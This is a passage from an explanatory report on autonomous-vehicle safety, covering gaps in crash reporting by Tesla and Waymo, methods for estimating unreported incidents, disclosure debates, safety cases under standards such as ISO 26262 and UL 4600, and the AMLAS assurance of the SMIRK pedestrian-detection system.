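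NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, in about 2.4 million cars. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024. It told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes "could have led to under-reporting". Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions also revealed additional crashes in glare, dust or similar conditions. In each of them, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, which looks like an error by a learned component.

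Even a regulator with logs and video cannot always determine what happened in a crash. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and classified 131 of them, or 14 percent, as indeterminate. It sorted most of the rest by circumstances, such as hitting something ahead or losing grip on a wet road, and did not use any category that identified a component.

Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a parked car, is a better candidate for a feature whose failures seldom do harm. According to Electrek, NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 after identifying 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, in millions of sessions, with no reported injuries. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Tesla's updates improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, so components probably did make errors. The cars moved slowly enough that these errors mostly damaged gates,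 garage doors and parked cars. Owners may not report every scraped garage door, but they are more likely to report an injury.

| Sector | Most likely reason for the shortage of known component failures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Few harmful failures, and causes not traced in public | Many crash reports, few injuries, few stated causes |
| Level 2 cars | Crashes not recorded or not traced, and some details withheld | Telemetry gaps, late reports, redacted narratives |
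| Driverless trucks | Few in service | About 30 trucks at Aurora |
| Passenger aircraft | None known in service with learned control | No announced approval at the end of 2025 |
| Medical devices | Failures not noticed or not traced | Over 1,600 authorised devices, few reports attributed to an algorithm |
| Rail and factory robots | Cannot be judged | No count of machines with learned components |

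### From 1,000 errors to one public case

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a large number of errors can leave almost no public trace. A component error is hazardous here if it could cause a crash unless corrected.

| Step | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous component errors | | 1,000 |
| The error ends in a crash | 5 percent | 50 |
| The company learns of the crash | 80 percent | 40 |
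| The company reports it | 90 percent | 36 |
| The report has a public narrative | 60 percent | 21.6 |
| Somebody publicly traces the crash to the component | 5 percent | 1.08 |

In this example, 1,000 hazardous errors a year lead to about one public case. If the engineers improve the network so that it makes only 100 hazardous errors, the expected number of public cases falls to about 0.1. The same drop occurs if the network stays the same but the share of reports with a public narrative falls from 60 to 6 percent. A reader who sees only the final count can't tell whether the network became safer or less was disclosed. Even if errors stay at 1,000 a year and disclosure doesn't change, about one year in three would produce no public case by chance, treating the cases as independent.

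Counts from earlier in the reporting chain can help distinguish an improved network from reduced disclosure. If the network improves, the company files about 4 crash reports instead of 36, but if the company only withholds more narratives, it still files 36. However, the company would also file about 4 reports if its data link broke and it learned of 8 percent of crashes instead of 80 percent. The fleet would then look ten times safer, and only a source independent of the company could reveal the error.

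In this example, publishing every narrative would raise the expected number of traced cases only from 1.1 to 1.8, while tracing half of the published crashes would raise it to nearly 11. In practice, publishing narratives makes some tracing possible, so the two steps aren't fully separate. Still, a campaign against redaction will achieve little if the narratives describe only what the car did.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

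Police records, the obvious second source, are also incomplete. A meta-analysis of studies from thirteen countries, cited in *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026), found that official statistics include nearly all deaths but a much smaller share of slight injuries. In New Zealand, researchers who linked hospital and police records found that police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants who went to hospital after a crash, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026).

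Minor crashes are reported even less often. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, estimated that about 77 percent of rear-end crashes with only property damage go unreported. He assumed that milder crashes are more common and that more severe crashes are more likely to be reported, then used the reported crashes to estimate how many were missing. The result depends on the curves he chose to represent these two relationships.

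Two incomplete lists can be more informative than either one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robotaxi company reports 60 crashes in a city, the police record 50 crashes involving its cars, and 30 crashes are on both lists. The company's list contains 30 of the police's 50, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all crashes, there were 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 of them. In general:

estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number on both lists

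The two lists together contain 80 different crashes, so the method estimates that 20 are on neither.

*Counting the Uncounted* relays the two assumptions that fail most often in this method. The first is that the lists are independent, so a crash's appearance on one doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. The second is that every crash has the same chance of being recorded. Neither assumption is safe here. Companies learn of some crashes from the authorities, and NHTSA checks police reports and news coverage for crashes that companies have left out. Both practices increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low.

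Differences in severity have the same effect. In a hypothetical set of 200 crashes, 50 are severe. The company and the police each record 80 percent of the severe crashes, while the company records 20 percent of the 150 minor ones and the police 10 percent. If the two lists are independent within each severity group, the company has 70 crashes, the police have 55, and 35 are on both lists. The formula gives 110, just over half the true number. Applied separately to severe and minor crashes, it gives 50 and 150, which is correct. Anyone using the method should therefore split the lists by severity first.

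Comparison with police crash records works well for robotaxis, because a police officer can see who operates the car. It works badly for Level 2 cars. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that police crash records don't show whether automation was on. The records include nearly all deaths, but nobody can tell from them which deaths occurred in crashes where automation was on.

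Comparing news and police accounts of individual crashes with Tesla's redacted federal reports still helps. Electrek has done this, and says it has confirmed several crashes in which the public heard nothing about driver assistance. In one of them, a 23-year-old driver died in Clute, Texas. Police suggested a possible medical episode, while Tesla's report recorded driver assistance as engaged and a speed of 104 mph. The police account alone was therefore incomplete, although Tesla's report doesn't show that the software caused the crash.

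### Cameras, courts and insurers

The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's illegal passes whether or not anyone crashed. In the chain above, 950 of the 1,000 errors never end in a crash, and cameras are one of the few outside sources that can record such cases. But the bus cameras record only one kind of behaviour in one kind of place, and their footage can't show which component was responsible.

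Lawsuits can give outsiders access to a company's own recordings. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find key data from the crash. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the impact. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded damages of about $243 million against it. Electrek alleges that Tesla lied and misled police and plaintiffs to hide the data. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Either way, the crucial evidence existed for years before anyone outside the company could use it. Court cases are too rare and unusual to show how often this happens, and settlements usually keep the evidence private.

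Insurance claims cover far more events. An injured person has a financial reason to claim even if the company never files a crash report. The large reduction in injury claims found in the Swiss Re study therefore usefully supports the view that Waymo's cars seldom hurt people, although Waymo took part in the study. A claim records an injury and a payment, but gives little evidence of whether a perception network missed something.

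### What press-based databases add

Several public databases collect incidents involving AI, mostly from news stories. In *SoK* (2024), May, Krüger and Leich combined four of them, with about 2,400 entries in total, and selected 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023 that posed risks to safety or security. They relied on the databases' own quality controls and didn't verify each incident.

Incident collections that draw on news reports are useful for finding leads. They include events that no crash-reporting rule covers, and can list an incident from a local television story long before a regulator opens a case. But their counts depend on what journalists choose to cover, so they may include a robotaxi that hit a parked car but miss an industrial robot that injured a worker.

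Comparing these incident databases with each other is also a poor way to estimate how many incidents are missing. May and colleagues note that most entries in three of the databases also appear in the fourth, the AIAAIC repository. The overlap is large because the databases draw on the same publicity, so the two-list formula would wrongly suggest that few incidents were missing. An incident database is more useful when compared with a source compiled differently, such as hospital records or recall filings.

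### The arguments for secrecy, and replies

Companies argue that failure data contain trade secrets. In January 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to block the release of parts of Waymo's permit application and related correspondence, which someone had requested under the state's public records law. The material included how Waymo's cars and staff deal with emergencies and how the company analyses collisions. A Sacramento court granted a preliminary injunction the next month. Tesla made a similar argument when it answered the audit of its late reports. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) states that competitors could use the marked material to improve their own software and investigations, and asks NHTSA to keep it secret permanently.

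Companies have some reason to object to disclosing why a network failed, because finding out is expensive and competitors would get the answer free. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), based on interviews with twelve employees of self-driving companies, found that the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage. But the public benefits if a competitor uses the answer to avoid a similar crash. A rule that binds every company also makes disclosure fairer, because each shares its own lessons and receives everyone else's. The objection is much weaker for a plain account of a collision than for source code or training data.

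US law makes it easier for companies to keep information broadly secret. Tesla cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision under which commercial information is confidential if a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company that always withholds such information therefore has a stronger claim than one that has published some of it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Responses to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2022) records that Tesla's answers to an early request about Autopilot have no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of them.

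Liability is another worry. If a lawyer can quote an engineer's frank explanation to a jury, the next explanation will be vaguer. The solution is to limit how people can use a report while still disclosing the event. US law already bars the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, but the agency still publishes them. Injured people can prove their cases with other evidence.

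Publishing data can make a candid company look worse than its rivals, as California's disengagement reports could. Tesla warns that "nefarious actors" could use its data to smear the brand. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that published counts invite misleading comparisons.

Limited disclosure makes Waymo's crash rates hard to compare between cities. Dividing each city's share of the 648 crashes by its estimated miles gives 10.2 crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.9 in Phoenix. But the estimate allocates recent miles in proportion to each city's total Waymo miles up to December 2025, and Phoenix has had the service for much longer. Austin's recent mileage was probably higher than estimated, and its crash rate lower. Publishing monthly mileage for each city would fix this.

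Secrecy doesn't prevent misleading comparisons, because companies make their own. In a letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complain that Tesla compared its own crashes involving air bags with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, and counted FSD as involved only if it was on within five seconds of the crash. Each choice makes FSD look safer. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the senators add that former Tesla employees who labelled videos described near misses with children. If those accounts are accurate, Tesla has recordings of failures that would not appear in crash reports.

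Regulators make mistakes too, and publication lets others find them. In 2017 NHTSA stated that the rate of air bag crashes in certain Teslas had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature. An outside statistician obtained the underlying data only after a lawsuit. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* shows that complete mileage was missing for more than half of the cars. Among the rest, the crash rate had gone up by 59 percent. The data therefore couldn't support the 40 percent figure, which people had quoted for two years. The increase doesn't prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because the cars with complete mileage may not be typical.

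Pedestrians and cyclists did not agree to share the road with these systems, so they have a claim to know how the systems fail, including the software version, the conditions, what happened and how far the fleet drove. That claim doesn't extend to the code, or to the names and vehicle numbers that Tesla also asks NHTSA to protect.

### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation shows that regulators can collect candid reports and still publish a great deal. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their identities before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The NTSB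 investigates accidents separately and publishes reports that name the airline and the aircraft.

NASA runs the scheme because pilots might not report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. The reports are voluntary, so their number doesn't measure how often something goes wrong.

The scheme doesn't transfer directly to driverless cars, because a robotaxi has no pilot to notice and describe a mistake, and a network that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't record the error. The FAA's programme for sharing flight data is a closer model. Airlines contribute recordings from routine flights, and analysts search the pooled data for hazards without identifying the airline. Robotaxi companies already keep comparable recordings.

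The National Academies recommend something similar for machine learning. Each field would have a publicly funded, independent body, and companies would have to report crashes and near misses that happen because a system misinterprets its surroundings. The body would analyse the causes and publish regular safety assessments. Experts would update test scenarios to reflect recent failures, and vary them so that developers couldn't train systems just to pass them.

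This proposal would address the biggest losses in the chain, because it covers errors that don't end in a crash and has someone outside the company trace their causes. As worded, however, it requires a report only when a misinterpretation caused the event. A company would have to find the cause before it knew whether to report, and one that didn't investigate would have nothing to report. Basing the duty on observable events, such as emergency braking or a safety operator taking the wheel, would avoid this problem, and the independent body could then look for the cause.

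NHTSA objected to near-miss reports because of the extra work. It estimates that the current crash-reporting order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours for each of 110 companies, which is modest for businesses that run fleets of robotaxis. Near misses would be far more numerous than crashes, so a workable rule would need a narrow definition and mostly automatic reports. A definition based only on braking force would exclude cases in which a car didn't brake because it never detected the pedestrian.

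## Building the safety case for a prototype vehicle

A prototype has no service record, and test driving alone can't supply enough miles to establish its safety. The developer therefore has to argue from other evidence that the vehicle is ready, usually in a safety case. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, the safety case has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Safety cases predate driverless cars; Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

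A safety case covers a "given application", so a prototype needs at least two. While a safety operator is aboard, the developer has to show that the operator will notice errors in time to correct them. Uber's operator was looking away, and Avride's operators had too little warning. For driverless service, the developer has to show that the car is safe without an operator. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach to the driverless case only and leaves test operations to a separate publication.

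### From the design domain to safety requirements

A safety case starts by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, because the hazards depend on them. A domain that includes residential streets on weekday mornings also includes stopped school buses, even if the specification doesn't mention them. The definition also has to record the road layout, because in many US states oncoming traffic doesn't have to stop for a school bus on the other side of a divided highway. Narrowing the domain is often the quickest safety measure. A car that stays off the road at school pick-up times will meet few stopped buses, but it will also carry fewer passengers.

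Next, engineers look for hazards. In STPA, a common method developed by Leveson, they take each command the system can give and ask whether it could cause harm if the system doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon. For example, if the system ends the command "stay stopped" too soon, a car that has halted for a school bus could drive on while children are still crossing.

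Waymo sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives. In-service operational hazards come from everything around it, such as badly secured cargo. An illegal pass is a behavioural hazard, but a remote agent's wrong answer can cause it. Engineers who study only the driving software will miss that cause.

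The developer then decides how much risk is acceptable. In ISO 21448, this limit is called an acceptance criterion, and a validation target is the value used to argue that the system meets it. One criterion is seldom enough. Favarò and colleagues' 2023 paper classifies tests of driving behaviour along five dimensions, including how severe the harm could be and whether the car started the conflict or responded to somebody else's mistake. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover only responses to other people's mistakes. A car that passes a stopped bus starts the conflict, so even a perfect score on those tests would be no evidence about this hazard.

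Finally, the developer turns each criterion into requirements for parts of the system. ISO 26262 grades requirements that guard against malfunctions. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of controlling it from 1 to 3. A sum of 7 gives the lowest grade, A, and a sum of 10 gives the highest, D. Suppose a computer fault could release the brakes beside a stopped bus. A child could die (severity 3), and nobody could be relied on to intervene (difficulty 3). If an average driver meets a stopped bus about once a month, exposure is 3 and the grade is C. Exposure could reach 4 for a robotaxi that works near schools all day, which would raise the grade to D and require stricter design and testing.

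### Where each standard stops

| Standard and edition | What it contributes | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Identifies dangerous malfunctions of electronic systems and grades the rigour needed to prevent them | Doesn't cover a system that works as built but misjudges the scene |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Looks for situations in which a working system is unsafe, including ones nobody has thought of yet | Leaves faults to ISO 26262 and sets no universal target |
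| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Adapts both approaches to AI components, including their training data | Sets no acceptable error rate |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Covers design and testing of whole Level 3 and Level 4 systems, where no driver is the safety net | Gives a framework, with no number for "safe enough" |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Lists the topics a safety case must address | Doesn't prescribe the tests or the form of the argument |

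*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cite these editions. A safety case should name the editions it uses, since later ones may differ.

In the school bus example, the standards cover different problems. ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that erases the command to stay stopped. ISO 21448 covers a camera network that can't make out flashing lights against a low sun, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the shortage of such images in its training data. ISO/TS 5083 covers how the whole car reaches a safe state if its cameras fail. UL 4600 prompts developers to ask whether the safety case has left out something like remote assistance.

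Following all five standards doesn't prove that a car is safe, and it falls furthest short for end-to-end systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that developers of these systems can't base a safety case on standards alone, because validated standards for such designs don't exist yet.

### A worked fragment: the stopped school bus

The following fragment is invented, including its numbers, but its columns resemble the table Waymo uses internally.

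**Top claim.** The risk that the car illegally passes a stopped school bus is acceptably low.

The context for the safety case is one named software release in driverless service in Austin, on streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and night and in rain. The school buses have red lights and stop arms, and remote agents are available.

**Acceptance criteria.** The car illegally passes a stopped bus in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, and every test in which it moved towards a crossing child has been resolved by release.

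The first criterion allows 100 illegal passes per million encounters. The developer allocates 40 of these to detection, 40 to planning and 20 to remote assistance.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the car misses an active bus in at most 40 of a million encounters | Results on recordings the developer didn't use for training, covering many bus types, angles and light conditions | A lorry hides the stop arm; the district buys a new bus model; many frames of one bus count as separate encounters |
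| **Planning:** after recognising the bus, the car leaves too early in at most 40 | Proof that "stay stopped" outranks other driving goals; track and simulation tests with long stops and side streets, repeated for each release | Another feature overrides the stop; a changed prediction model triggers that feature more often; simulated buses behave too simply |
| **Remote assistance:** a wrong answer sends the car past in at most 20 | Agents' error rate in blind trials with realistic video; the share of encounters in which the car asks | Video is delayed or blurred; agents do better in trials than on a long shift; the car asks more often than expected |

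The sub-claims depend on each other, so a change to perception can invalidate the remote-assistance claim even if remote assistance stays the same. If the car asks an agent about 1 percent of stopped buses, agents answer 10,000 questions per million encounters and are allowed to wrongly clear the car 20 times, or once in 500 answers. If a less certain detector makes the car ask about 10 percent, the same 20 errors are spread over 100,000 answers. The limit is then one error in 5,000 answers, which is a lot to expect of tired people.

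Evidence is also scarce. Demonstrating the top claim with 95 percent confidence takes 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass, according to the rule of three, which divides three by the permitted failure rate. A test fleet that meets 20 stopped buses a day would need 1,500 school days, or more than eight school years. The detection claim alone takes 75,000 encounters, because each part of the system has to fail less often than the whole system is permitted to. Developers can test detection on stored recordings, but most of the evidence about planning has to come from simulation and staged tests.

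If a doubt remains, the developer can gather more evidence, narrow the claim or change the design. For example, engineers could keep the car stopped while its own cameras still detect flashing red lights, even if a remote worker's "No" would otherwise release it. That would have kept the car from acting on the kind of error a remote worker in Michigan made in January 2026. But a car might then sit for a long time behind a broken-down bus whose lights are stuck on.

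The table also assumes that nothing else can make the car pass a bus, which none of its rows supports. For example, the car might get its own position on the map wrong and treat the bus as being across a median. No test can show that the list of causes is complete, so the safety case has to include a plan for detecting passes after release and suspending service if they occur.

A safety case can show that a vehicle meets its safety criterion without showing that the criterion is right. For example, a limit of about one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped school buses would allow a fleet that encounters 1,000 a day to pass one illegally about every ten school days. Parents in Austin might reject that limit even if human drivers pass buses illegally more often.

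### How Waymo and BMW decide on release

Waymo's fullest account of its decisions comes from Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. The company reviews each release against twelve criteria. Six concern how the car will probably drive:

- how well it avoids collisions that others start, compared with a model of an attentive human driver
- predicted collision rates
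- improper stops and stranded cars
- compliance with traffic law
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- performance in situations that could cause severe injuries

The other six mostly concern whether work is complete and under control. They cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, known risks and monitoring in the field.

Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on the release. A Safety Board approves the targets in advance, which makes it harder to move them after a disappointing result. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the board then approves or rejects the release.

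When it approves a release, the board can exclude dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and limit the mileage in each city. A mileage cap limits how much harm an undiscovered defect can do, although it doesn't make any single trip safer. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Waymo acknowledges that single events have blocked releases. People combine the twelve results by judgment because Waymo doesn't think the total risk can currently be fully quantified.

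BMW's approach is more numerical. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the release and regulatory approval of the company's first Level 3 system. Engineers estimate the uncertainties in each hazardous scenario from designed experiments, field data and expert knowledge. They run many randomised simulations to estimate the remaining risk, then vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result. The aim is a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes.

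The two companies may disagree about totals because their products differ. BMW's system was designed for slow motorway traffic with a driver available to take over, so it faces fewer hazards than a robotaxi downtown. A calculated total is easier to challenge than a committee's judgment because a critic can ask for each input. But some of the inputs are expert judgments, and the total omits any hazard that nobody identified.

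Outsiders can check whether Waymo has a criterion for a given type of risk, who is responsible for it, and whether the service's later crash record is consistent with a sound decision, but not the targets, scores or evidence. Waymo calls its 2023 account "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the 2025 paper leaves out all targets. Waymo's traffic-law criterion can include success rates per encounter, which is the right measure for school buses. Yet about three months after the 2025 paper appeared, Waymo issued the release it later blamed for illegal passes. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had set no target for school buses, had set a lenient one, or had relied on tests that missed the problem.

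There is also no industry norm to compare Waymo's targets with. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that companies do not agree on how to show that they are ready to deploy.

### What regulators require before release

**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. No federal standard tests whether an automated system drives well, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale. It can examine a certification afterwards, as it is doing with Tesla's Cybercab. The National Academies contrast this with aviation, where the FAA generally becomes involved early in development. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on updated guidance for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The planned chapters include safety management, but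 the guidance will be voluntary.

At the end of 2025, the California DMV issued separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment. A company applying for deployment had to define its operational design domain, describe its testing, and certify that it was satisfied the vehicles were safe. To carry paying passengers, it also needed permission from the state's utilities regulator. The DMV was revising its permit rules at the time.

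**European Union.** A national authority must approve the automated system before a manufacturer can sell vehicles that use it. Regulation 2022/1426 contains the technical rules. A Commission recital, reproduced in Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), explains that driverless vehicles have entered the market under a scheme for small production runs. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that this removed the production limit for automated valet parking. However, a UK Government memorandum on a later EU proposal treats the limit as still in place until that proposal takes effect. Automated parking is much easier to assure than driving across a city.

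On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. A manufacturer must present a safety case, run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and monitor its vehicles after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on this evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). This approach suits learned components because a developer could tune them to pass a fixed test, but it makes the outcome depend on how thoroughly assessors examine the evidence.

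The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under the older one, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer treaty, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). In those countries, the vote alone doesn't bind manufacturers. News reports also disagree on the start date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to apply within about a month, while an official from the working group responsible told AFP January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the regulation under the older treaty, because member countries have six months to object.

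Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle legally counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it. The safety principles for authorisation must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The full scheme is planned for 2027, so there is no completed authorisation yet to use as a model.

### Confirmation bias and unpublished arguments

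A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and collects support for it. Leveson argued in a 2020 paper on the limits of safety assurance that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. She also objected to writing the argument after engineers have finished the design, when it is expensive to discover that the system is unsafe.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. They had also left many of the hazards they did identify unresolved. The review also criticised the firm that served as independent adviser.

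Waymo responds by recording doubts in the safety case itself. Its template has columns for limitations and counter-arguments, and writers must explain why they rejected the alternatives. Separate teams write the safety case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for the company that wants to launch. These measures address Leveson's point about structure. They work only if someone thinks of the right doubt, such as whether a rule about not blocking buses could override a rule about stopping for them, and has the standing to delay a release over it.

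An outside assessor has less reason to agree with the developer, but the Nimrod case shows that formal independence isn't enough. The assessor also needs access to the raw evidence, time to examine it and the power to withhold approval. European approval authorities have that power, but no US federal body does. The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use. They also recommend reviewing deployment plans in advance, much as boards review research on human subjects.

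Secrecy makes bias in a safety case harder to correct, because outside critics can't raise the doubts its writers missed. Waymo argues that publishing its methods reduces this concern, and it does let other engineers criticise the approach. But outsiders can't tell from the methods alone whether the evidence is convincing. Companies could publish their claims, criteria, targets and known limitations while keeping code and recordings private. If Waymo had published a permitted rate of illegal passes per school-bus encounter, Austin's school district could have compared it with the rate its own cameras recorded.

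## Testing the learned component before it controls a vehicle

A car's safety case depends on claims about its learned components, such as that a detector misses at most 40 stopped school buses in a million encounters. Engineers can test many of these claims on recorded or simulated images before the component controls anything. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a six-stage method for this work in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They developed it at the University of York, mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and finish training before entering service. Each stage ends in a written argument, and together these arguments form the component's safety case.

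| Stage | What it produces | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that this component has to meet | Engineers rely on a person or a second sensor that won't catch the error |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | A target counts harmless and dangerous errors equally |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification | Labels are wrong, or some kinds of people are nearly absent |
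| 4. Model learning | The trained model, internal test results and a log of design decisions | The model fits quirks of its training data |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or mathematical proofs | Developers see the verification data and tune the model to it |
| 6. Deployment | Tests inside the whole system and a log of known erroneous behaviour | A component that passed alone fails with real sensors or hardware |

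Later tests often can't reveal mistakes from the early stages. AMLAS assumes the requirements from the first stage are correct, so a component can pass every test and still be unsafe if engineers overlooked a hazard. If engineers set a target for overall accuracy on speed signs in the second stage, misreading 40 mph as 30 counts the same as misreading it as 70, which is far more dangerous.

Errors in the data can also distort test results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came from patients who were 93.6 percent male. In another case, three eye specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. A model tested on those images had 30 percent fewer errors against the second set of labels than against the first, so a measured error rate depends partly on how the right answers were decided.

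### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

Most developers keep their component tests private, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, with public code and data, for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules check whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if both checks pass.

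The design domain is deliberately easy, limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. In the scoping stage, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking hard when there is none. They judged that a driver could usually still brake for a missed pedestrian but couldn't counteract sudden unwanted braking. SMIRK's limit on false detections is therefore much stricter than its limit on misses.

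The data come from eight simulated human figures, each run through 616 scenarios that vary the walking speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios use geometric shapes such as cones and cubes, which SMIRK should ignore. Each figure appears in only one of the three data sets. The training set contains a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes. The verification set contains a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. One partner company led the training and another led the verification.

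The detector is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million parameters that draws boxes around the pedestrians it finds. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. The check for unfamiliar inputs uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK permanently rejects an object if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It skips this check for objects closer than 10 metres, where the check proved unreliable.

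The verification results show what the check gained and what it cost.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

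SMIRK also easily met its requirements to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. Without the check, the detector produced twice as many false detections as allowed. With the check, SMIRK rejected every geometric shape, but the number of images in which it missed a pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

In testing, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3 percent of five-image runs. This is below the 3 percent limit used in the tests but above the 1 percent allowed by the written requirement, which casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

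The averages also hide a problem with one of the three figures, the construction worker, who accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. He appears in about a third of the verification images. If the same is true of the images taken within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in about 8.5 percent of his images at that range, which is over the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues examined the child separately, as the most difficult case, and found the results within the limits, but they don't report the equivalent result for the worker.

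The check probably rejected him because he looked different from the three people in the development data. SMIRK doesn't brake for an object the check has rejected, so it sometimes failed to brake for a person its detector had already found. This design follows from the first-stage judgment that unwanted braking was harder for a driver to control than missed braking. A robotaxi has no driver to brake for a missed pedestrian, so its designers would need a different approach, such as making it slow down for anything unfamiliar.

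Tests of the whole system didn't reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which barely slowed before hitting her. SMIRK also passed tests that repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

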